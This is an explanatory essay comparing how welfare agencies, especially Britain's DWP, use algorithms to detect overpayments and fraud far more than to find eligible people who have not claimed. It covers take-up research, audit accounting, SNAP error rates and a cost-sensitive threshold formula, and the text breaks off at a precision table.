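# Algorithms that find fraud and algorithms that find eligible claimants in welfare systems

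## Two uses of the same welfare records

Welfare systems pay money to people whose circumstances fit a set of rules, such as low income, disability, old age or having a child to bring up. To do this, welfare agencies must keep records of where claimants live and what they have been paid, and in many countries staff can also look up wages in the tax office's files. Staff can search these records for people who receive more than the rules allow, or for people who receive less than they could, including those who have never applied. Computers make either search possible across millions of people, and agencies have used them far more often to find overpayments than to find unclaimed money.

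One question is why they have done so, and another is how a system's objective, meaning what its builders set it to maximise or minimise, decides whose errors count. The two searches may also need different safeguards, because a mistaken accusation does a different kind of harm from a mistaken invitation to apply. Overpayments and unclaimed support both involve large sums. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) that it overpaid £9.9 billion in Britain in the year to March 2026. Ghelani, Godoy and Hession (2025) estimated in *Missing Out 2025*, written for the benefits-calculator company Policy in Practice, that £24.1 billion in benefits and discounted tariffs would go unclaimed in 2025/26.

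### From application to debt

Most benefits have to be claimed. A legislature sets the conditions, and a person who seems to meet them applies and sends evidence. An official or a computer checks the evidence and works out an amount, and the agency starts to pay. The claimant must then tell the agency about changes. East Devon District Council's *How have you worked out my earnings?* gives people one month to report a significant change, such as a new employer, a different hourly rate or regular overtime, and warns of civil penalties for missing the deadline.

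How much claimants have to report depends partly on which records the agency can already access. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. For most employees, DWP takes earnings from the reports that employers send to the tax office and adjusts the award each assessment period, according to Revenuebenefits' *RTI and Universal Credit*. Self-employed people report their own earnings. DWP noted in a 2025 factsheet that it also relies on claimants to report savings and time spent abroad, and debts can build up when those reports are wrong or late.

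Agencies also review claims they are already paying. Between August 2022 and March 2025, DWP's staff and contractors reviewed 1.15 million Universal Credit claims in a programme called Targeted Case Review, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Where DWP finds that it has paid too much, it can lower or stop the award and ask for the money back. It recovered about £1.2 billion in the year to March 2026.

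### Wrong payments and missing ones

Official statistics divide wrong payments by cause, and an invented household can illustrate the categories. Ruth Carey rents a flat with her eight-year-old son, works part-time in a shop and receives Universal Credit.

If Ruth's partner moves in and she doesn't report it, knowing that a second wage would cut her award, DWP's statisticians would class the resulting overpayment as fraud. Their definition requires that the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to understand how it affected the award. There must also be evidence of fraud or a suspicion of fraudulent intent, so figures for "fraud" can include cases where intent is only suspected. If Ruth instead starts cleaning houses on Saturdays and doesn't report the money because she thinks small sums don't count, the overpayment is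 claimant error, provided nobody suspects her of fraudulent intent. If she reports the work at once but DWP takes two months to act, the overpayment is official error, which means it resulted from a failure to act, a delay or a mistaken assessment by the authorities, and no outsider materially contributed.

The overpaid amount could be the same in all three cases. A record of Ruth's earnings can show that she left something out but not why, so a computer that compares records has no direct way to tell fraud from an honest mistake.

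Errors can also cause underpayments. If Ruth sends in a new tenancy agreement and a clerk enters the old rent, she gets too little, and DWP counts an underpayment. If her rent goes up and she forgets to report it, she loses just as much, but DWP does not count an underpayment. Until 2024, DWP counted such cases as underpayments caused by claimant error. After a review, it moved them into a separate publication, *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026), reasoning that people are not legally eligible for an increase until they report the circumstances behind it. Unfulfilled eligibility is therefore the extra money that existing claimants could get if they reported everything accurately. Oddly, one of its two largest sources in Universal Credit is claimants not telling DWP about changes or new claims to other benefits that DWP itself pays. The National Audit Office found that DWP's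 computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds on a claimant, which may partly explain this.

The last category is people outside the system. After the shop cut her hours, Ruth was eligible for Universal Credit but did not claim it for eight months because she believed it was only for people without jobs. This is non-take-up, which Frey and Hyee, in a chapter for the OECD, define as not receiving a benefit for which one is eligible under the statutory rules. Take-up is the share of eligible people who do receive it. DWP's *Income-related benefits* estimates measure take-up both by the number of people and by the amount of money. The money figure is usually higher because people with more to gain are more likely to claim.

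### Why eligible people do not claim

In France about a third of the households eligible for the minimum income benefit do not receive it in a given quarter. Frey and Hyee find four recurring barriers in the research: poor information, the effort of applying, stigma, and a payment too small to seem worth it. In a survey across 27 OECD countries, 36% of respondents were unsure whether they would qualify for benefits, and 51% expected the application to be long and difficult.

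The evidence on stigma is weaker. Reviews of programme evaluations suggest that stigma deters people much less than effort and confusing information do, but researchers mostly measure it through survey proxies and cannot easily reproduce it in an experiment. Take-up of Pension Credit, a British top-up for pensioners on low incomes, is much lower among households entitled to small payments. DWP's *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* (2025) estimates that in 2023 to 2024, 86% of households entitled to more than £150 a week received it, against 30% of those entitled to less than £5.

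Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2024), in *Take-up of Social Benefits*, put the decision into one line. A person applies if

b + ε − c − s > 0

where b is the amount they are eligible for, ε their error in guessing that amount (negative if they guess too low), c the trouble of applying and s the stigma. Accurate information sets ε to zero. That brings in people who had guessed too low, but it also puts off people who had guessed too high, and it does nothing for anyone whose c is larger than b. The formula helps to explain what the team found among French job seekers. Those who attended a meeting where social workers checked their eligibility and helped with the forms were 31% more likely to take up a new benefit; an online simulator that told people what they could get had no significant effect. The researchers take effort to be the main obstacle, while allowing that a website may simply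 inform people less well than a social worker does.

The fear of having to pay the money back is another deterrent, which the formula would have to include in c. Frey and Hyee cite research on the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American tax credit for low-paid workers, which found that few recipients chose early payment, because they feared, possibly without cause, that they would be overpaid. If this fear is common, an agency that pursues debts hard may frighten off some of the people it is failing to reach.

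### Four techniques

The simplest kind of automation is rule-based calculation. A program uses the formula in the regulations to calculate Ruth's award from her wage, her rent and the fact that she has a child. The same formula lowers the award when her wage rises and raises it when her wage falls. Such a program can also produce estimates for people who are not claimants. Canada's online estimator for old-age benefits applies the rules to whatever figures an anonymous visitor types in. Adams reports in *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage*, a companion chapter to Frey and Hyee's, that it gave about 48,000 estimates a month after its launch in November 2022.

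Data matching compares two sets of records to find disagreements or gaps. The *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, which covers a British scheme for comparing public bodies' records, describes matching as an automated process that involves no decisions. A match may point to an inconsistency, but Great Yarmouth Borough Council tells residents on its *National Fraud Initiative* page that nobody can assume fraud or error until someone has investigated.

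Earnings data is the clearest example of the double use. In 2018 DWP began sending councils automatic alerts, drawn from employers' tax reports, about people on Housing Benefit, an older payment towards rent. An alert was triggered when a claimant started a job, or when a claimant's income changed significantly after a stable period (no more than one fluctuation in the previous three months). A fall in wages could entitle the claimant to more help, but in *A5/2018* (2018), the circular announcing the service, DWP said the purpose was to prevent overpayments. That year it gave councils £25 million for staff to work through the alerts and similar referrals.

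Comparing records can reveal a wage missing from a benefit claim, which suggests an overpayment. The Pension Credit analysis used the same kind of comparison to look for unclaimed money. DWP's analysts began with records of the Winter Fuel Payment, which cover almost every pensioner household in Great Britain, and added the tax office's data on employment and occupational pensions. They then applied the Pension Credit rules to each household and looked for low-income households that seemed eligible but were not receiving the benefit.

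Agencies can use risk scoring when no rule gives the answer. A model learns from past cases which features tended to accompany a recorded outcome, called the label, and then ranks new cases by how likely that outcome is. Since May 2022, DWP has used such a model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans against a claimant's first payments. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker. Developers could also train a model on records of people who turned out to be eligible, and use it to rank households for a phone call. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, gives a partly technical reason why agencies have seldom done this: fixed rules are enough for many kinds of eligibility screening, whereas machine learning is good at finding patterns, which suits a search for hidden signs of fraud. Zajko also argues that how such a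 model works often matters less than the objective its builders choose.

With automatic enrolment, an agency uses records it already holds to award or renew a benefit without an application. Canada writes to some people when they turn 64 to say that their old-age pension will start the month after they turn 65. Close to half of new pensioners get it this way, and the others still have to apply because the government lacks enough data on them. Each July, the government also checks again whether the people it has enrolled qualify for a low-income supplement, provided they have filed a tax return on time. This check serves both purposes, since it can end the supplement for someone whose income has risen or start it for someone whose income has dropped.

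### Wrongly flagged and missed

All these methods wrongly flag some people and miss others. A person is wrongly flagged if the system flags them for fraud they did not commit or a benefit they are not eligible for. A person is missed if they did commit fraud or are eligible, but the system does not flag them. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

In a fraud check, a wrong flag means an honest claimant has to find bank statements and tenancy papers, perhaps wait for money while a caseworker reads them, and live under suspicion for a while. A missed case lets an overpayment continue, which increases the eventual debt. In outreach, the agency contacts people who may be eligible and invites or helps them to claim. A wrong flag there usually leads to an unnecessary letter and maybe an afternoon spent on a form that ends in refusal, while a missed person continues to go without the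 money. But if the agency pays people automatically when they are flagged, a wrong flag results in an overpayment to someone who never asked for the money.

DWP's Pension Credit analysis contains both errors, for reasons its analysts identified. They had no data on savings, so they probably counted some better-off pensioners as eligible, especially in affluent areas. They also had no data on housing costs, which can raise entitlement, so they left out others who would qualify. Legislation introduced in January 2025 provides for DWP to obtain information from banks, and DWP's *Code of practice on eligibility verification notices* lists helping people receive the correct amount among its aims. But the National Audit Office describes the power as a way to verify claimants' eligibility, which would not cover pensioners who have never claimed.

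In 2024-25, the Targeted Case Review found that 20% of the claims it examined were incorrect, against the 24% DWP had expected, so about four in five people under review had a correct claim. DWP's random sample for its fraud statistics found errors in 24% of claims, a higher rate than the targeted reviews. DWP told the auditors that the comparison is limited, because the reviews aim at larger errors while the sample counts anything above 10p. Still, precision, the share of flagged claims that are incorrect, means little without knowing what random selection would have found. The model for advances does better by that comparison, as DWP estimates it is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group.

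Precision also leaves out everyone the system missed. To count them, an agency has to examine people it had no reason to pick, which is why DWP reviews a random sample. But the sample includes only existing claims, so reviewers might find Ruth's unreported rent but not the eight months in which she did not claim. For unclaimed periods like that, DWP relies on a household survey and a model of who would have been entitled.

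## Official accounts, budgets and registers: why fraud detection is automated first

The OECD (2025) reported in *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* that by May 2025 the European Commission's online inventory, Public Sector Tech Watch, listed 58 uses of AI in social protection by national governments, 17 by regions and 40 by local authorities. The OECD does not divide these 115 uses by purpose, so its totals do not show whether agencies look for fraud more often than for eligible people. The evidence on that comes from surveys and descriptions of cases.

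Governments mostly use AI in social programmes to answer clients' questions, process paperwork and detect fraud, according to the OECD. Fraud detection is not the most common use, since chatbots alone made up more than a fifth of 230 AI-enabled public services in one European review. Outreach is much rarer. The OECD treats reducing non-take-up largely as a future use, and its main current example is a virtual assistant that Madrid's social services use to phone people over 75 and ask whether they are lonely. The calls look for people who need help, not for unclaimed benefits, and have led caseworkers to contact more than 600 people.

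Dubois and Peroni (2025), in *Digitalisation of social protection*, surveyed a wider set of tools, many of which involve no AI. Their report covers the EU and Norway and was written for Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions. They found fraud detection in Belgium's unemployment insurance, Italy's workplace accident scheme and Spain's temporary disability benefit, while Malta uses AI to look for irregular patterns in sickness and unemployment claims. Eurofound summarises the report as finding that agencies often use digital tools to identify overpayments but rarely to detect non-take-up. In a blog post, *Europe's digital welfare revolution* (2025), Dubois called the tools "conspicuously skewed" towards fraud and overpayment. Dubois and Peroni reviewed the systems country by country, but they did not publish a tally to support this judgement.

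In October 2025 Britain's DWP had one machine learning model in use, which scores requests for Universal Credit advances, and four more in development. The National Audit Office described all five as tools against fraud and error. Three of the new ones target undeclared self-employed earnings, savings and partners. DWP also told the auditors that Denmark has around 100 machine learning models to help tackle fraud. That figure is second-hand, but it suggests what a government with well-connected records can build. In a written answer headed *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood told Parliament that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That is compatible with the auditors' account, because the advances model refers requests to caseworkers, not investigators.

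### Systems that a count of AI misses

These counts probably exaggerate the imbalance. If eligibility checks run on fixed rules and fraud checks use machine learning, as Zajko describes, a government could automate both but list only the fraud system in an AI register.

Such a register could leave out a lot of automation that doesn't require a model that learns from past cases. In 2023, Norway's welfare agency automatically decided 61% of maternity and paternity awards, 51% of old-age awards and 26% of sickness awards. By December 2024, the figure for sickness benefit had reached 70%. Austria, Estonia, Hungary, Norway and Sweden all use birth registrations to start child or family benefits for most parents.

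The result also depends on how a register's editors define AI. In Catalonia, energy companies must keep supplying poor households that stop paying their bills, and a public consortium has built a system to check which households qualify. The companies send a monthly list of customers in arrears, and the system gathers data on each household, applies a fixed set of rules and prepares a report for the company. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* counts this system as AI because the OECD's definition covers programs that follow explicit rules. A researcher who reserved the term for machine learning would leave out this system, one of the few in Europe that look for eligible people.

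The Dutch government avoids part of this problem by asking public bodies to register "impactful" algorithms of any kind. The Algorithm Register's *About algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that identifies people entitled to help so that officials can offer it. But the entries can still be hard to sort. Since April 2025 The Hague has used a program that calculates, from wage data in tax returns, how much income to offset against a resident's welfare benefit. According to its register entry, *Automatic verification of income on Social Security benefit* (2025), the program supports checks on income. A researcher could correctly classify it as either calculating awards or preventing overpayments.

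Adding rule-based systems therefore narrows the gap, but most of them process claims that people have already made, or pay benefits that do not depend on income. Dubois and Peroni found that minimum-income and housing benefits, which go to people in more vulnerable situations, tend to be less digitalised. Germany has automated its universal child benefit but not the income-tested one, partly because German law keeps the relevant registers separate. For means-tested benefits, governments routinely check existing claimants for overpayments but still rarely search for people who have never claimed.

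### What Britain's accounts count

Britain publishes estimates of both benefit money paid wrongly and money that doesn't reach the people entitled to it, so we can see how officials treat each. DWP spent £311.2 billion on benefits and the State Pension in the year to March 2026. The table gives DWP's estimates of what went wrong, from the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), and an outside estimate of unclaimed support by Ghelani and colleagues. The auditor calls spending "irregular" when it does not conform to what Parliament intended.

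| Kind of money | Estimate for 2025-26 | Auditor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid through fraud | £6.8 billion | Irregular |
| Overpaid through claimant error | £2.0 billion | Irregular |
| Overpaid through official error | £1.1 billion | Irregular |
| Underpaid through official error | £1.2 billion | Irregular |
| Unfulfilled eligibility of existing claimants | £3.7 billion | Regular |
| Benefits and discounted tariffs that nobody claimed | £24.1 billion | Outside the accounts |

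Overpayments came to 3.2% of spending, or 6.0% excluding the State Pension, which is rarely overpaid. The auditor has used 1% as the benchmark for whether irregular payments are "material", meaning large enough to matter to Parliament. DWP has always been well above that, and the auditor has now qualified its accounts for 38 years in a row, formally stating that part of the spending did not comply with the law. These qualifications embarrass the department and bring its senior officials before Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts, which has pressed DWP for years to set annual targets for reducing fraud and error.

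Official error is irregular whether it raises or lowers a payment, so the auditor objects either way if a clerk enters the wrong rent for Ruth Carey, the invented claimant of the previous section. If Ruth herself forgets to report a pay rise, the extra benefit is also irregular, and DWP can ask for it back. But if she forgets to report a rent increase, the auditor regards the lower payment as regular, for the same legal reason that led DWP to reclassify such cases. Although that is a fair reading of a system that pays people based on what they declare, it leaves her with no claim to arrears.

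Until 2022-23 the auditor reported claimant-error underpayments as irregular, at 0.7% to 0.9% of spending. DWP has since reclassified them as unfulfilled eligibility, but the money still goes unpaid. Outside the State Pension, underpayments from official error are about 0.5% of spending, or 2.7% with unfulfilled eligibility included. The reclassification does not affect the current audit opinion, because overpayments alone are far above 1%. But DWP could now earn a clean opinion without reducing unfulfilled eligibility.

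The auditor still reports the £3.7 billion because it is relevant to how well the system performs. But the National Audit Office said its 2025 study of whether DWP was tackling overpayments effectively did not cover underpayments. The study is about value for money, and it measures success by how much DWP reduces overpayments.

One of the auditor's complaints about overpayments could also apply to unfulfilled eligibility. DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from another benefit, even though DWP pays that benefit and has it on record. Since 2018-19 the auditor has argued that the resulting overpayments, £62 million across the benefits measured in 2025-26, are official error. DWP's statistics on unfulfilled eligibility also include claimants who miss out because they did not report a change in another DWP benefit. In Pension Credit, these claimants missed out on roughly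 £55 million, or 0.9% of spending. By the auditor's reasoning that would be official error too, and so irregular, but in its report the auditor makes the argument only about overpayments.

### Benefits that nobody claimed

People who have never claimed appear only in DWP's take-up statistics, and the estimates for 2023 to 2024 covered pensioners' benefits but not Universal Credit. The main estimate of unclaimed support across the whole system, £24.1 billion, comes from Ghelani and colleagues, who are outside government. It is about two and a half times DWP's estimate of overpayments.

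The overpayment estimate is firmer than the estimate of unclaimed support. DWP's random samples covered 91% of spending in 2025-26. Nobody can sample claims that were never made, so Ghelani and colleagues modelled them, and the company they wrote for has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the true amount of unclaimed support would have to be less than half their estimate to fall below overpayments.

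DWP has a stated ambition to cut overpayments to 2.8% of spending by 2028-29, which would be the lowest rate since 2003-04. The measure includes the old tax credits to make the comparison with earlier years fair. The department also has an annual savings target for its counter-fraud work. In 2024-25 the target was £1.7 billion and it saved an estimated £2.0 billion.

The auditor's report on the 2025-26 accounts mentions no equivalent for unfulfilled eligibility or take-up. Dubois and Peroni reviewed the digital strategies of EU governments and found targets for online use, processing times and user satisfaction, but their examples include no target for the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Britain once had a take-up target. In its 2004 Spending Review, the government committed to paying Pension Credit to at least 3.2 million households by 2008. A 2018 Scottish law requires ministers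 to publish a strategy for promoting take-up, but it does not set a number.

### The American error rate

The United States offers a test of whether Britain's accounting explains the imbalance, because American law treats overpayments and underpayments more alike. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 defines an improper payment as one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. Agencies must estimate improper payments every year in programmes where the risk is significant, and publish targets for reducing them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the total for fiscal year 2024 at about $162 billion, of which 84% was overpayments.

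The most consequential of these estimates concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government has paid for the benefits and the states have run the programme. State reviewers recheck a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and federal reviewers check part of their work. The payment error rate is then

error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits paid

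so that a dollar too little counts as much as a dollar too much, and the two do not cancel out. In fiscal year 2024 the national rate was 10.93%, of which overpayments contributed 9.26 points and underpayments 1.67.

As enacted, Congress's budget law of July 2025 makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027, and the share depends on the state's error rate. States with an error rate below 6% pay nothing. The state's share of benefit costs is 5% for error rates from 6% up to 8%, 10% for rates from 8% up to 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. Some states with very high error rates may start later. If residents of a state receive $2 billion a year in benefits, an error rate of 7.9% costs the state $100 million and a rate of 8.1% costs it $200 million. The law also raises the states' share of administrative costs from half to three-quarters, which leaves them with less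 money for the staff who could prevent errors.

Wrongful denials do not enter this formula. Reviewers draw a second sample, of households whose application the state refused or whose benefits it stopped, to calculate a "case and procedural error rate". A case counts as an error if the decision was invalid or if the state failed to follow procedure, for example by sending a defective notice. The rate does not measure how much money the households lost, and it has no effect on what a state pays under the 2025 law. If an eligible family misses an interview or cannot find a payslip, the refusal may be procedurally correct and not count as an error.

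A state can therefore lower its payment error rate by asking for more proof, even if some eligible people give up. The incentive is clear, though it is not yet known whether states will act on it on a large scale. Congress used to offset it slightly. Between the farm bills of 2002 and 2018, the federal government paid states bonuses totaling $48 million a year, partly for reaching more eligible people or processing applications on time. The 2018 law ended the bonuses.

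An error rate that counts overpayments and underpayments equally is not enough to make an agency look for people it has missed. The sample is drawn from households that already receive the benefit, as it is in Britain, and people outside the system are covered by a separate statistic that has no money attached to it.

### Real losses and credited savings

Agencies may have automated fraud detection first for several reasons, the simplest being that the losses are large. DWP estimates that overpayments cost it £8.6 billion in 2025-26, even after recoveries. Some of this goes to organised criminals. DWP's estimated savings reached £3.9 billion in 2020-21, which the National Audit Office says was partly due to stopping one large organised attack.

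When the pandemic brought a surge of new claimants in 2020, DWP suspended some controls to pay them quickly, and the overpayment rate for Universal Credit rose from 9.4% to 14.5% in a year. It has since fallen to 8.5%. Some of the rise may reflect differences between new and existing claimants, but DWP had accepted that fraud and error would go up. Early checks can also help claimants. In 2024-25 DWP recorded new overpayments for 1.0 million Universal Credit claimants, averaging £1,350 per claimant, and earlier correction would have left them with smaller debts.

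Fraud and error get more attention than unclaimed benefits, though the unclaimed sum may be larger. The way budgets credit savings explains more of this than the size of the losses does. The government has awarded DWP £6.7 billion for 2020-21 to 2028-29 specifically for work on fraud and error, on the understanding that the work will reduce benefit spending. The Office for Budget Responsibility includes the expected savings in the official forecasts. In 2023 the civil service's chief operating officer set a general expectation that departments should get back three pounds for every pound spent on countering fraud. DWP did not have to meet it, but told the auditors that it expected to do better.

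Before a project to reduce overpayments begins, its forecast savings can therefore offset part of its cost on paper. If DWP instead helped 10,000 pensioners to claim Pension Credit through outreach, benefit spending would rise, and DWP's measure of its counter-fraud work, estimated savings in benefit spending, would not capture the result. Any later gains, such as lower demand for health or social care, would be harder to trace and would mostly fall in other budgets.

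There is some direct evidence that the funding shapes the work. DWP first planned for its Targeted Case Review to save £2 billion by 2026-27, and later raised this to £13.6 billion by March 2030. In the three years to March 2025 the programme received £447 million of earmarked money and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £1.30 for each pound. That ratio should improve if the corrected claims stay correct, since the costs come first. The earmarked money has gone mainly to activities that yield savings DWP can count. DWP has generally had to use its ordinary running budget to pay for better processes that prevent errors, although the National Audit Office considers prevention the best value.

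DWP estimates that its machine learning model saved £4.4 million over three years, about a tenth of one per cent of the £4.5 billion saved by all counter-fraud work in the same period. People do most of the work. By January 2025 a contractor had about 2,600 people reviewing claims, on top of the 3,100 staff DWP had put on the reviews by April 2024. The priority, staff and money given to counter-fraud work came before the algorithms.

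Budgets are not the only influence, however. Governments in Norway, Estonia and elsewhere have automated awards to save administrative work, even when this means paying more people. This reason is strongest for payments such as child benefit, where officials would otherwise process an application from nearly everyone. It is weaker for people who never apply, because they cost the agency nothing to administer.

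### Claims, records and legal powers

The law gives agencies a reason to examine claimants that it does not give them for other people. Once someone claims a benefit, they must supply information and the agency must check it. People who have not claimed have usually not agreed to any check, and an agency that searches their tax and household records may be intruding on people who don't want help. These rules shape the whole procedure in Catalonia. Before automation, it involved five data exchanges, three consent steps and a manual assessment, and the consortium estimated that more than half of eligible households missed out. The system has removed much of the paperwork, but other household members must still give explicit consent before anyone can see their tax data. The consortium has proposed presuming consent for essential benefits, with a right to opt out.

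Privacy law can also block fraud detection. German health insurers lack a firm legal basis for pooling billing data nationally to look for fraud. But legislators have often been more willing to make exceptions for fraud detection than for finding eligible claimants. Critics of Denmark's welfare payment agency object that its fraud control algorithms can use the personal data of millions of people, some of whom receive no welfare payments. That weakens the idea that agencies leave non-claimants alone out of respect for their privacy.

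The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to help it check whether claimants meet the rules, a power Parliament designed to find fraud and error rather than unclaimed benefits. The checks start from accounts into which DWP already pays certain benefits, and a bank might report that such an account holds more savings than the rules allow. Ministers expected the whole Act to deliver gross savings of £1.5 billion by 2029-30. Greenwood's answer to Parliament lists the power among the measures against fraud and error, alongside extra investigators and a commitment to save £14.6 billion by 2030-31.

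The power cannot supply the savings data missing from DWP's Pension Credit analysis because it does not cover pensioners who have never claimed. A bank's report might occasionally lead staff to an underpaid claimant, but only incidentally, because the reports identify people who may have too much money for the benefit they get.

Legal limits therefore explain part of the imbalance, mainly for people outside the system. They cannot explain the neglect of existing claimants, because DWP already holds those people's records, including records of the other benefits it pays them, and has the power to check those records.

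The difficulty of measurement also explains only part of why fraud detection is automated first. DWP's samples measure unfulfilled eligibility as well as overpayments, so the department knows a good deal about where existing claimants miss out. In Universal Credit, about 21 in every 100 claims are overpaid and about 10 in every 100 have unfulfilled eligibility. In Disability Living Allowance, which now accepts new claims only for children, 2 in every 100 claims are overpaid and 20 have unfulfilled eligibility. Reviewers trying to correct as many of these awards as possible would look mainly for families receiving too little, who outnumber those receiving too much by about ten to one.

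Those families would be hard for a computer to find. All the unfulfilled eligibility in Disability Living Allowance arises because someone's condition has worsened or they need more help, which wage records and bank balances don't show. Unfulfilled eligibility in Universal Credit should be easier to find, because it arises largely from rent and other benefits, which do leave records. If technical difficulty were the main reason for the imbalance, DWP would probably have automated the search for the Universal Credit cases already.

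### Political pressure and public opinion

Politicians may simply be responding to voters who dislike fraud. There is also a serious argument that fraud control protects public trust, since taxpayers may be less willing to pay for benefits if they believe that many recipients cheat. But the evidence that public anger is rising is weaker than one might expect. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of people in the British Social Attitudes Survey who thought it "not wrong" or only "a bit wrong" to hide £3,000 of earnings from the benefit office rose. DWP uses this softening of attitudes, along with other evidence, to argue that society is becoming more prone to fraud and that more control is needed. Its forecasts assume that the underlying tendency grows by 5% a year. The Committee of Public Accounts has replied that a growing tendency to commit fraud need not mean growing losses.

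In February 2026 the committee also said it expected DWP to take official error as seriously as fraud and claimant error, since reducing official error is largely within the department's control. The auditor found that DWP's latest report describes work on overpayments in general, and asked the department to address the causes of official error specifically.

Surveys have found limited public enthusiasm for AI in welfare. In the OECD's 2024 survey of 27 countries, 40% of respondents agreed that using AI to help process and approve applications is good for the people who use public benefits, and 25% disagreed. Only 32% trusted their government with the data it collects on them through digital tools and AI. In a 2022 survey of Australians, 60% supported AI in general, but support for its use in particular social services ranged from 31% to 39%. None of these questions offered a choice between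 finding fraud and finding eligible claimants, so the answers cannot show that the public wants fraud detection first.

National averages can also hide the views of the people a system affects. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain to weigh faster benefit decisions by an AI system against a loss of accuracy, such as more wrongful refusals. On average, participants accepted a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing than others to accept AI. Each group also predicted the other's answers. Non-claimants overestimated how far claimants would accept the trade, even when they were paid for accurate predictions.

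The experiments were about how quickly applications are decided, and participants did not compare fraud checks with outreach, but the results are still relevant to how agencies choose. Claimants are a minority in most populations, and made up about a fifth of the representative American sample. If a government uses general opinion to set an acceptable level of error, it will mostly be following people who are not affected by the errors and who misjudge those who are.

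## The arithmetic of errors: how the objective decides who is flagged

How much error an agency should accept depends on how much harm its mistakes do and whose losses it counts. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that Ruth Carey is hiding a wage. If the agency suspends her payments, it will probably be punishing an honest claimant, but if it does nothing, it may go on overpaying her. To choose, it has to compare the harm from each mistake.

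### When to act on a score

Let p be the probability that the suspicion is true, w the cost of acting on the wrong person, and m the cost of missing the right one. If the agency acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × w. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × m. Acting is cheaper when

p × m > (1 − p) × w

Multiplying out the right-hand side and gathering the terms in p gives

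p > w / (w + m)

The fraction on the right is the score above which the agency should act. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold in a more general form.

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs £1,000, through late rent, borrowing and days spent gathering papers, and a missed fraud costs £500. The threshold is 1,000 / 1,500, or 0.67, so the agency should not suspend Ruth. If the agency counts only the £50 of staff time that a wrong flag wastes, the threshold falls to 50 / 550, or 0.09, so it should suspend her. The same calculation can decide whether to write to Ruth about a benefit she may be missing. A needless letter costs £2, and without a letter £1,000 may go unclaimed. The threshold is 2 / 1,002, or about 0.002, so the letter is worth sending on a chance of one in 500.

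The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Elkan points out that the costs need not be money and could be wasted time or the severity of an illness. The formula can also be used to infer the cost ratio from a threshold. An agency that suspends everyone who scores above t is acting as if w / m were t / (1 − t). If it uses a threshold of 0.2 and the typical fraud is worth £500, then, whether or not anyone wrote the figure down, it is treating a wrongful suspension as costing £125.

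The two costs must be measured from the same baseline. Strictly, w is the cost of acting minus the cost of not acting when the person is honest, and m is the cost of not acting minus the cost of acting when the person is not. Elkan found an error of this kind in a well-known set of loan data, whose published costs treated a bank's missed profit and its lost principal as if they had the same baseline. A welfare agency could make a similar mistake by recording £500 saved when it stops a fraud and £500 lost when it misses one, which counts the same £500 twice. This would make m appear to be £1,000 and, if w includes only staff time, roughly halve the threshold, from 0.09 to 0.05.

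### Whose losses go into the sum

The threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.09 only because the agency has stopped counting what suspension does to Ruth. Neither she nor the model has changed. At the lower threshold, a claimant who only just qualifies for suspension has a one in eleven chance of being a fraud, so among such claimants the agency suspends ten honest people for each fraud it stops. The agency breaks even, because ten wasted checks at £50 each cost the £500 it saves, but the ten honest claimants lose £10,000 between them.

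An official may leave that £10,000 out because the budget has no line for it, but that is still a value judgment, since it gives the claimants' losses a weight of zero. More data could help the agency estimate how much a suspension costs a household, but the agency would still have to decide whether to count that cost.

American tax audits show how much the choice of objective can shift the burden. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, also pays the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the country's largest cash benefit for people on low incomes, so its audits are partly checks on a welfare payment. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. When they chose audits purely for the return on the IRS's own spending, nearly all fell on lower-income taxpayers. Postal audits are cheap,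 and the IRS mostly uses them for people on low incomes. The researchers note that their calculation included the auditor's recorded time but no cost to the taxpayer. Yet a postal audit can freeze a refund that a poor family needs for rent or car repairs, so the cheapest audits for the agency may be among the most costly for the people audited.

Some omitted costs would push the threshold down. Fraud checks may deter other people from cheating, and if stopping one fraud prevented another £500 of fraud elsewhere, m would be £1,000 and the threshold for suspension would be 0.5. But wrong flags deter people too, and research on EITC audits suggests that audits can put eligible people off claiming in later years. An agency that counts the fraud its checks deter should also count the eligible people they put off claiming.

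### Rare fraud and common eligibility

Precision depends heavily on how common the agency's target is. An agency might be able to flag 5,000 of 100,000 records, using a model that does three times better than picking at random, as DWP has claimed for its advances model. It could use the model to search for fraud in a group where 2% of people are committing it, or for unclaimed benefits in a group where 20% are eligible for one they have not claimed. The 20% rate is plausible only if officials have already narrowed the list, for example to pensioners with low recorded incomes.

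| | Search for fraud | Search for eligible non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| People the agency is looking for | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Found by flagging 5,000 at random | 100 | 1,000 |
| Found by the model | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,700 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 6% | 60% |
| Missed | 1,700 | 17,000 |

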